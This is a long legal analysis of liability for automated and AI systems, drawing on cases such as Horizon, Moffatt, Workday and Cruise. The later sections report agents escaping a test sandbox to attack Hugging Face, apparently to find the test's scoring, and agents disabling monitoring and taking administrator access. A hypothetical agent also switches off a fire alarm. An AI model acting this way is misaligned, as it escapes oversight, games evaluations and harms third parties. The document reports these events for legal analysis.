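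When the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2019 on taking property without a hearing, it had to assume that the allegations were true. Later evidence showed that the agency had sent the four remaining claimants notices with 30 days to protest, and had taken money or refused new benefits only months or years afterwards. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court held that no earlier case clearly forbade this, and gave the last two supervisors immunity. It did not decide whether the notices were lawful. The 2019 ruling stands, but it did not make any of these officials pay.

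Stephen Geskey, one of the two supervisors, testified in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) that he had advised against the automatic rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". It is unclear which director he advised. The other supervisor, Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

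A case against the state itself succeeded. The agency had told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but it took his tax refund anyway, then admitted three months later that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for violating the due process clause of the state constitution. The State of Michigan (2022) then settled for $20 million. Because of an earlier ruling on deadlines, the settlement left out people whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, by which time MiDAS had been running for 17 months.

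According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), an earlier settlement changed the process so that the agency notifies people by post as well as e-mail, matches wages to particular weeks, and waits until an appeal ends before collecting. Trained staff had been reviewing every potential fraud case since August 2015.

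### The checks in order

These cases support five duties, some much more firmly than others.

| Duty | Best support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | *Bridges* | Binds only public bodies and concerns bias |
| Measure errors in use | Rite Aid | Settled before any ruling |
| Sample outcomes | Rite Aid, indirectly | No case here expressly requires random samples |
| Let people contest | *Cahoo* (2019), Rite Aid | The *Cahoo* officials later won immunity |
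| Correct past cases | Bank of America, *Bauserman* | Both ended in settlements |

Sampling has the least legal support but takes the least work of any way to measure errors. Suppose Michigan had picked 20 of the computer's fraud findings at random in late 2013 and had someone investigate them. If 85% of all the findings were wrong, the chance that ten or fewer of the 20 would be wrong is about one in 4,000. A few days' work would almost certainly have exposed the problem before the agency had to refund more than $20.8 million. The sample has to be random because a chosen one may not be representative. Rite Aid's employees chose to record a third of alerts, and those may have been unusually bad or unusually easy to judge.

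Appeals cannot replace checking a sample of decisions, because they come mostly from people who received the notice, understood it and had time to fight it. Of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings that Michigan counted, appeals had resolved only 4,955, or 7%.

Michigan could correct its past cases because it still had the files. Rite Aid had no record of what its employees did after most alerts, so it would have struggled to find the shoppers it had wronged. An organisation therefore has to keep records before it knows of any error.

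### US federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have become less likely to demand tests for bias. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which can forbid a practice that harms one group more than others even if nobody intended the harm. The CFPB dropped many of its pending cases in 2025, and that November it proposed to remove disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation. In December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

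The president's order did not repeal any statute, and it doesn't bind states or private claimants. Massachusetts settled with Earnest less than three months after the order, and job applicants are still suing over screening software in *Mobley v. Workday*. The retreat on disparate impact also doesn't affect the duty that Bank of America broke, because a bank must investigate a customer's report of theft whatever group the customer belongs to.

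## Who is liable, and who has to prove what?

Michigan officials argued that MiDAS had caused the harm, not them, but the Sixth Circuit disagreed. Companies have tried the same defence with little success. When it fails, the parties dispute which firm or person was responsible and whether the claimant can prove it, often from records that the defendant holds.

### Why "the system did it" fails

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to its reply, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the claim.

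In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website. Treating the chatbot like an employee would not have helped Air Canada either, because a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers on its behalf.

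The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but said little about what reasonable care would have required. The airline had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot and argued mainly that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. An airline that had tested its chatbot on common questions and corrected the errors would have a better defence against a negligence claim.

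California enacted a similar rule in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute's definition of AI covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate outputs, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A program that only applies fixed rules might therefore fall outside the statute, though the ordinary law would still apply to its owner.

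Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame another person or entity. Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI agent manage its building, the agent switches off a fire alarm that kept interrupting its work, and a fire destroys the goods inside. The company can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the fire would have destroyed the goods anyway, that the agent's developer hid a known fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

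Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did comes close to the forbidden argument that it acted on its own, since both may describe the same event. But foreseeability depends on evidence about the company, such as whether it had tested the agent or had seen it switch off other alarms. The jury can also divide the fault between the company and the developer. An AI system is not a person or entity in the usual sense, so it should not be assigned a share of the fault, which would leave nobody to pay that part of the damages.

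The bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate, because a claimant still has to prove every element of negligence.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Liability can depend on what a defendant knew, but a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over contracts that two programs made at an absurd price.

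Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, using software that kept offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software to match. The software lost its feed of outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's system then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

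That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. When its software had too few orders to calculate a price, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoins, for 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was mistake, which allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened. The majority held that a court should examine what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew between writing it and when the contract was made. It would be enough that the programmer knew only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price and intended to exploit that,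 even without foreseeing the particular accident.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the software, had cut the preset price from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". By then the contracts existed, and B2C2 won its claim against Quoine for breach of contract.

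Because the court counts knowledge up to the moment of the contract, a firm has a reason to act on what it learns while its program is running, and can't rely on the programmer's innocent state of mind when writing the code. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that Quoine's software had failed, and had left his own running to profit from it, the court could have counted that against B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought any trader would have seen a fundamental error at once, as Boonen did. The majority replied that both sides had agreed to trade without a last look at the terms. Mance reached the fairer result on these facts, since nobody suggested that reversing the trades would have harmed B2C2 or anyone else. But under the majority's rule, traders know sooner whether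 a deal stands. Quoine could have avoided the dispute with a hard block on prices far from the market rate, like the one American brokers must have.

The majority's rule covers deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### When the supplier answers alongside its customer

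Many firms buy their automated systems from a supplier, and someone harmed by one may prefer to sue the supplier. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023 and did not name any employer as a defendant.

US employment-discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with the claim that Workday, as the employers' agent, had used software that put certain groups at a disadvantage. She relied on the allegation that Workday's customers "delegate traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants" to its tools, according to her order as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California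 District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. By contrast, a spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used its program to sort applicants by age and reject everyone over 40, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*.

An agent normally works under someone's control, yet employers can't inspect how Workday's software scores applicants. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if employers rarely use it. Employers can switch features off, override a result or cancel the contract. This argument may cover too many suppliers, because a spreadsheet company's customers can cancel too. The two suppliers differ in how much of the decision their software makes, and Chang distinguishes them on the same basis. The EU's highest court applied a similar test to SCHUFA when it asked how strongly lenders relied on its score.

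In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin disagreed, because an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in the hiring. An applicant therefore doesn't have to win a case against each employer first, but could still sue the employers separately.

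No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age law covers this kind of claim by job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In its latest filings, from 10 November, Workday asked her not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 who had already joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

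Workday says it "made none of the decisions" and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence whether employers had switched on a disputed feature (112 had) or not (nearly 500 had not). That comparison is weak evidence, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. But Workday says the data the claimants obtained from it contains no ages, so the group may struggle to prove its case even if the software did disadvantage older people.

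### What records can prove

A claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In a dispute about an automated system, the best evidence is often a log on the defendant's computers. The log can establish what the system detected, what it reported to the people in charge, and how they responded.

Logged times are especially useful. Suppose a chemical plant's automatic controller fails at 02:08 and sends an alarm at 02:10. The operator opens the alarm at 02:12, a tank overflows at 02:20, and she stops the controller at 02:40. The log shows that the alarm worked and that she saw it eight minutes before the overflow. The company now has to explain why she didn't stop the controller in those eight minutes. Perhaps she had no authority to stop it, or the stop control didn't work. Without the times, the company could claim that the alarm came too late, and the claimant could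 not refute it.

Missing records count against the party that should have kept them. Uber could not show what its reviewers in Kraków had done, and Knight had no written procedure for checking an installation. California alleges that OpenAI withheld records. But a missing log does not prove that oversight was inadequate, because a careful operator may have failed to write anything down.

When a party leaves out evidence, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the party did so because the evidence would have hurt its case. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal did this with the price of a bereavement fare. Moffatt remembered an employee quoting about C$380 for each flight, and Air Canada produced no other figure. The tribunal accepted C$380, added taxes and charges, and awarded C$650.88. It also ignored a defence based on the airline's terms because Air Canada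 had described the terms without producing them.

#### The Tesla crash data

The claimants in *Benavides*, who won about $243 million, struggled to obtain the car's record of the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. A hacker working with the claimants recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found its own copy. The claimants accused Tesla of concealment, but its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy and had not hidden anything on purpose.

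American federal courts are stricter than the tribunal in *Moffatt* about when a missing record counts against a party. If a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, but can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. In *Benavides* the data was eventually found, so the parties argued about whether jurors should hear how it was found. Tesla raised this dispute as one of its grounds for a new trial, which Bloom refused.

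Tesla reasonably argues that its conduct after the crash does not show that the car was defective before it. Jurors angry about the missing data might also award more. But jurors have to decide how far to trust Tesla's account of its own system, so they have good reason to want to know that Tesla was wrong about what was on its servers.

#### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the full record of its worst accident but left the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian, out of its reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

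Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, described the collision but not the dragging, although people at the company knew about it. Cruise said it had played the video in meetings with regulators, but its staff did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown the agency only the part of the video up to the car's first stop.

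| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

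The fines were for the reporting, not the crash, which another driver had started. Regulators use such reports to decide whether the rest of a fleet is safe. If a report leaves out a dangerous manoeuvre, the same software can stay on the road, so an incomplete report is itself a failure of oversight.

### The EU's new presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts manufacturers at a disadvantage if they withhold their records. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new rules treat software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity.

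A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive provides several ways to meet this burden.

| If the claimant shows | The court |
|---|---|
| Enough evidence to make the claim plausible | Orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence |
| That the manufacturer failed to disclose it | Presumes a defect |
| A breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Presumes a defect |
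| That an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Presumes a defect |
| A defect, and damage of a kind typical of it | Presumes causation |
| Excessive difficulty of proof despite disclosure, and that a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2027 whose software chooses the doses. One night she loses consciousness from low blood sugar, and the pump's screen shows two full doses within five minutes. The screen and her hospital notes should make her claim plausible. She asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the dosing log, the software update history and other users' complaints. If the manufacturer disobeys the order, the court presumes that the pump was defective. Too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar, so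 she can also ask the court to presume that the defect caused her harm.

If the manufacturer produces a log showing that an update caused the pump to repeat doses, she can prove the defect directly. Her case is harder if the log shows only that a neural network chose the second dose and her experts cannot work out why. She would then argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. The manufacturer could still win if the log showed that she had ordered the second dose by hand. If the manufacturer kept no log, her case would be easier to prove and the manufacturer would lose its best defence.

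The last presumption in the table will probably matter more in some countries than others. A German judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so letting a claimant succeed on what is "likely" is a large concession. Irish claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there.

Manufacturers worry that competitors will use disclosure to obtain trade secrets. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect confidential information. Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss such as Moffatt's airfare or a job applicant's lost wages. The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it doesn't help someone who says that a hospital or bank supervised its software badly.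 The European Commission proposed making negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

### The English presumption that computers work

English courts start from almost the opposite assumption, that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working before they relied on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this burdensome and ineffective. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the older presumption returned.

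That same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to repay any shortfall they were responsible for, and the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof. By 2015, more than 900 people had been prosecuted, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself.

Sub-postmasters could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Seema Misra's defence repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

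In 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

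Presuming that the computer was right is dangerous because the court then treats the computer's general reliability as evidence about an unusual result. Accounting software can be right about nearly every branch and still be wrong about most of the people it puts under suspicion, just as accurate face-recognition software can produce mostly false alerts.

The Post Office's failure to disclose evidence contributed to the injustice, as well as the presumption. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence, and if the Post Office had obeyed it, many defendants would have had the means to challenge Horizon. Bringing back the 1984 rule would also be burdensome, since almost all evidence now passes through a computer. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise. The party relying on a system would first disclose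 its known bugs, error reports and security audits. If these raised real doubt, that party would then have to prove that the system was reliable.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law. The ministry wanted to avoid making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message or breath test, so it needed a way to separate routine digital evidence from the output of a system like Horizon. Marshall's proposal depends less on drawing that line correctly, because a system's owner can easily produce a list of known bugs if it has kept one.

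## What have regulators and prosecutors asked of those who run AI agents?

An AI agent can make mistakes while doing the job it was programmed to do, as Horizon did, but it can also go wrong by taking steps that nobody planned. Regulators have begun to write down what they expect of firms that run agents, mostly as advice. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a test in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

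### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks to get a true measure of their ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

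The state says about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions, or about one every 12 seconds. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, an outside group that investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

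Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's lawyers make their factual allegations on "information and belief", meaning that they believe them but do not claim first-hand knowledge. No judge has ruled on any of the allegations.

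| Alleged failing | What California points to | What OpenAI could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Known danger | OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Whether a general warning made this attack foreseeable |
| Flawed test environment | The agents reached the internet | Whether a careful developer would have found the flaw beforehand |
| Weak monitoring | Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for | What the policy required for tests like this one |
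| Missed warning signs | Signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped | Who saw the signs, and how clear they were |
| Poor disclosure | OpenAI acknowledged over 80 losses of control but made only 27 public | What counts as a loss of control |

The allegation about warning signs could matter most. California says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would be worse than missing them. If an engineer saw them and let the tests continue, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Two Sigma, whose staff had identified the weakness that later hurt its clients. If the signs were in logs that nobody read, they would be more like Knight's 97 e-mails, and the state would need to show that a careful developer would have read them. OpenAI would still find this harder to excuse than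 Knight did, because the state says the company had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight.

The state also criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards while it experiments with its models. This criticism is weaker by itself, because a developer cannot find out how dangerous a model is if a filter makes it refuse to try. Uber also had a technical reason for switching off its Volvo's emergency braking. But both companies then had to rely more on their remaining safeguards. With the filters off, OpenAI depended on the sandbox to contain the agents and on its monitoring to catch any that got out.

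#### More than 80 incidents

The California Attorney General describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that were discovered later, including attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The state's best evidence is probably the count of more than 80 losses of control, because OpenAI supplied it to the attorney general's office. The count is hard to interpret, though, because a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening one forbidden file to an attack on another company. Only about a third of the incidents were public, and California says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the other 50 or so were.

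The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated. Bonta announced on 1 October that he had subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued less than seven weeks later. The state says that by then OpenAI had handed over only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, but redacted messages are a limited response if the state had asked for a list of incidents.

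Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The report is better evidence that the danger continues, since a report from October cannot show what OpenAI knew in July. Continuing danger matters because the state wants a court to control how OpenAI runs its tests from now on.

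### Why the state did not sue for negligence

The complaint often uses the language of negligence, such as foreseeable harm, missing safeguards and a lack of proper oversight, but its heading names only two statutes. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people.

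The state has not explained its choice, but a negligence claim would have suited it poorly. A negligence claimant must have suffered harm, and the victim here was Hugging Face. Hugging Face might also struggle with a negligence claim, because its losses were probably financial and California's highest court has refused to recognise a general duty to avoid purely economic loss. In addition, the usual remedy for negligence is compensation for past harm, while Bonta mainly wants to change OpenAI's future conduct.

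The Unfair Competition Law avoids these problems. The attorney general need not show that anyone lost money, and a practice can be "fraudulent" simply because it is likely to deceive the public. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not have it, the state could win on that point without proving how much monitoring a careful developer would have done. A company's own promises can therefore set the standard, as they did for the health insurers that had told customers a doctor would decide.

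Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to people who used ChatGPT, and its complaint has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Those claims make more sense when a state can point to injured users of a finished product. In California's case, by contrast, the dangerous conduct took place in a research test, and nobody was physically hurt.

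#### Can an unsafe test be a public nuisance?

The nuisance claim is less conventional. Under California law, the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court must weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as it would in negligence. The state's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. The court required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard, which may be one reason California repeatedly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

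OpenAI can respond that the paint was already on the walls of people's homes, whereas most of the harm California fears has not happened. It can also argue that breaking into one company's servers interferes with a private right, not a public one. Courts elsewhere have resisted expanding nuisance law. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's highest court rejected the state's nuisance claim over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioid painkillers.

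California replies that anyone with a computer connected to the internet could be the next target and has to pay for protection. The argument has some force as economics, because a developer that saves money on containment may leave thousands of other organisations to spend more on defence, at no cost to itself. But most of those organisations would have to defend themselves against human hackers anyway, so the state would need evidence of how much OpenAI's tests add to the danger.

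### What the state wants

California wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalties depend almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But the court could count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. If a court found that OpenAI had sent a misleading safety statement to a million Californians and imposed the maximum for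 each, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A judge would be unlikely to go that far, but counting statements may still make the penalty for the deception claim far larger than the penalty for the claim about the tests themselves.

The court order could still matter more than the penalties, because a judge would have to decide what containment and monitoring OpenAI's tests need. A coalition of state attorneys general has already made more specific requests. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition wants OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until the company can show that it can test safely, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation. The request to stop testing has no legal force, and it would reverse the usual burden of proof, since in court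 California has to prove that the testing is unlawful.

### OpenAI's answer

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing future incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In its own report of 26 August, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

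The point about other labs is a version of the defence that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tug owner said that hardly anyone else had radios either. It could even help California, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, a careful developer should have prepared for it. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and that the model did so and then went further than asked. A developer reading about that case would have had some reason to check its own sandbox before running a hacking test.

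But the defence is stronger against the nuisance claim. If no lab has yet found a reliable way to contain these models, OpenAI can argue that it acted reasonably given what anyone knew how to do. The state could reply that a developer that cannot contain a test should run it on a smaller scale or not at all. The defence does not help against the deception claim, because OpenAI could have described its monitoring accurately whatever other companies were doing.

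OpenAI also said the incident did not affect customer data. This seems to contradict Hugging Face's report that five customer datasets were accessed, but OpenAI may have meant only its own customers.

OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case before trial, but a refusal would not mean that OpenAI had done what California says.

### Private suits over agents' actions

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued over the attack before California did, filing its own case in the same San Francisco court on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

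This suit rests on California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The group also cites AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

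The word "knowingly" is likely to be the main obstacle. AB 316 removes one defense, but it does not treat defendants as knowing something they did not know. OpenAI knowingly ran a hacking test, but it says it learned only afterwards that the agents were inside Hugging Face. The claim would be much stronger if staff had known that agents were already reaching outside systems and had let the test continue. The same missing fact about the warning signs therefore matters in both cases.

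In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, applied the computer crime law to an AI agent. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for customers. Chesney granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to show that the agent had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The ruling was provisional and concerned permission, so it gives little guidance on how closely a company must watch its agents. Perplexity had also designed Comet to visit Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have directed the agents to Hugging Face.

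Final judgments on the actions of AI agents are hard to find. *Moffatt* comes close, but Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions and could not book a flight or refund a fare.

### Why the frontier AI law required no report

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

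The first reason is stronger. Access to five datasets falls far short of a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The second reason is more doubtful. The exclusion for evaluations appears in a category of incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. An incident is exempt from that category if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could argue that escaping from the test was a different behaviour, which the test was not designed to elicit. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, so the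 incident might fall outside the category anyway.

Even a report to the state would not have informed the public, because the law does not require developers to announce incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first attempt, then signed this one after Wiener softened it to overcome industry opposition.

A reporting threshold based on damage misses escapes that were harmless only by luck. But if developers had to report every agent that strayed outside its test environment, officials might receive hundreds of trivial reports, and developers might test less. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent reached a system belonging to someone else. That is easy to establish, and the rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

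The same law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That could be relevant to the allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the monitoring described in its own policy. The complaint's heading does not list this law, but an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

### What regulators have written about agents

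California's judge will have few written standards to consult. Regulators have published some expectations for AI agents, but most are not binding and the rest have not taken effect.

| Source | Who it is for | Operative words | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA report, December 2025 | American brokers | Agents acting "without human validation and approval" | No |
| Singapore framework, January 2026 | Organisations using agents | "Make humans meaningfully accountable" | No |
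| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | "Effectively overseen by natural persons" | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | Yes, from the same dates |

#### FINRA

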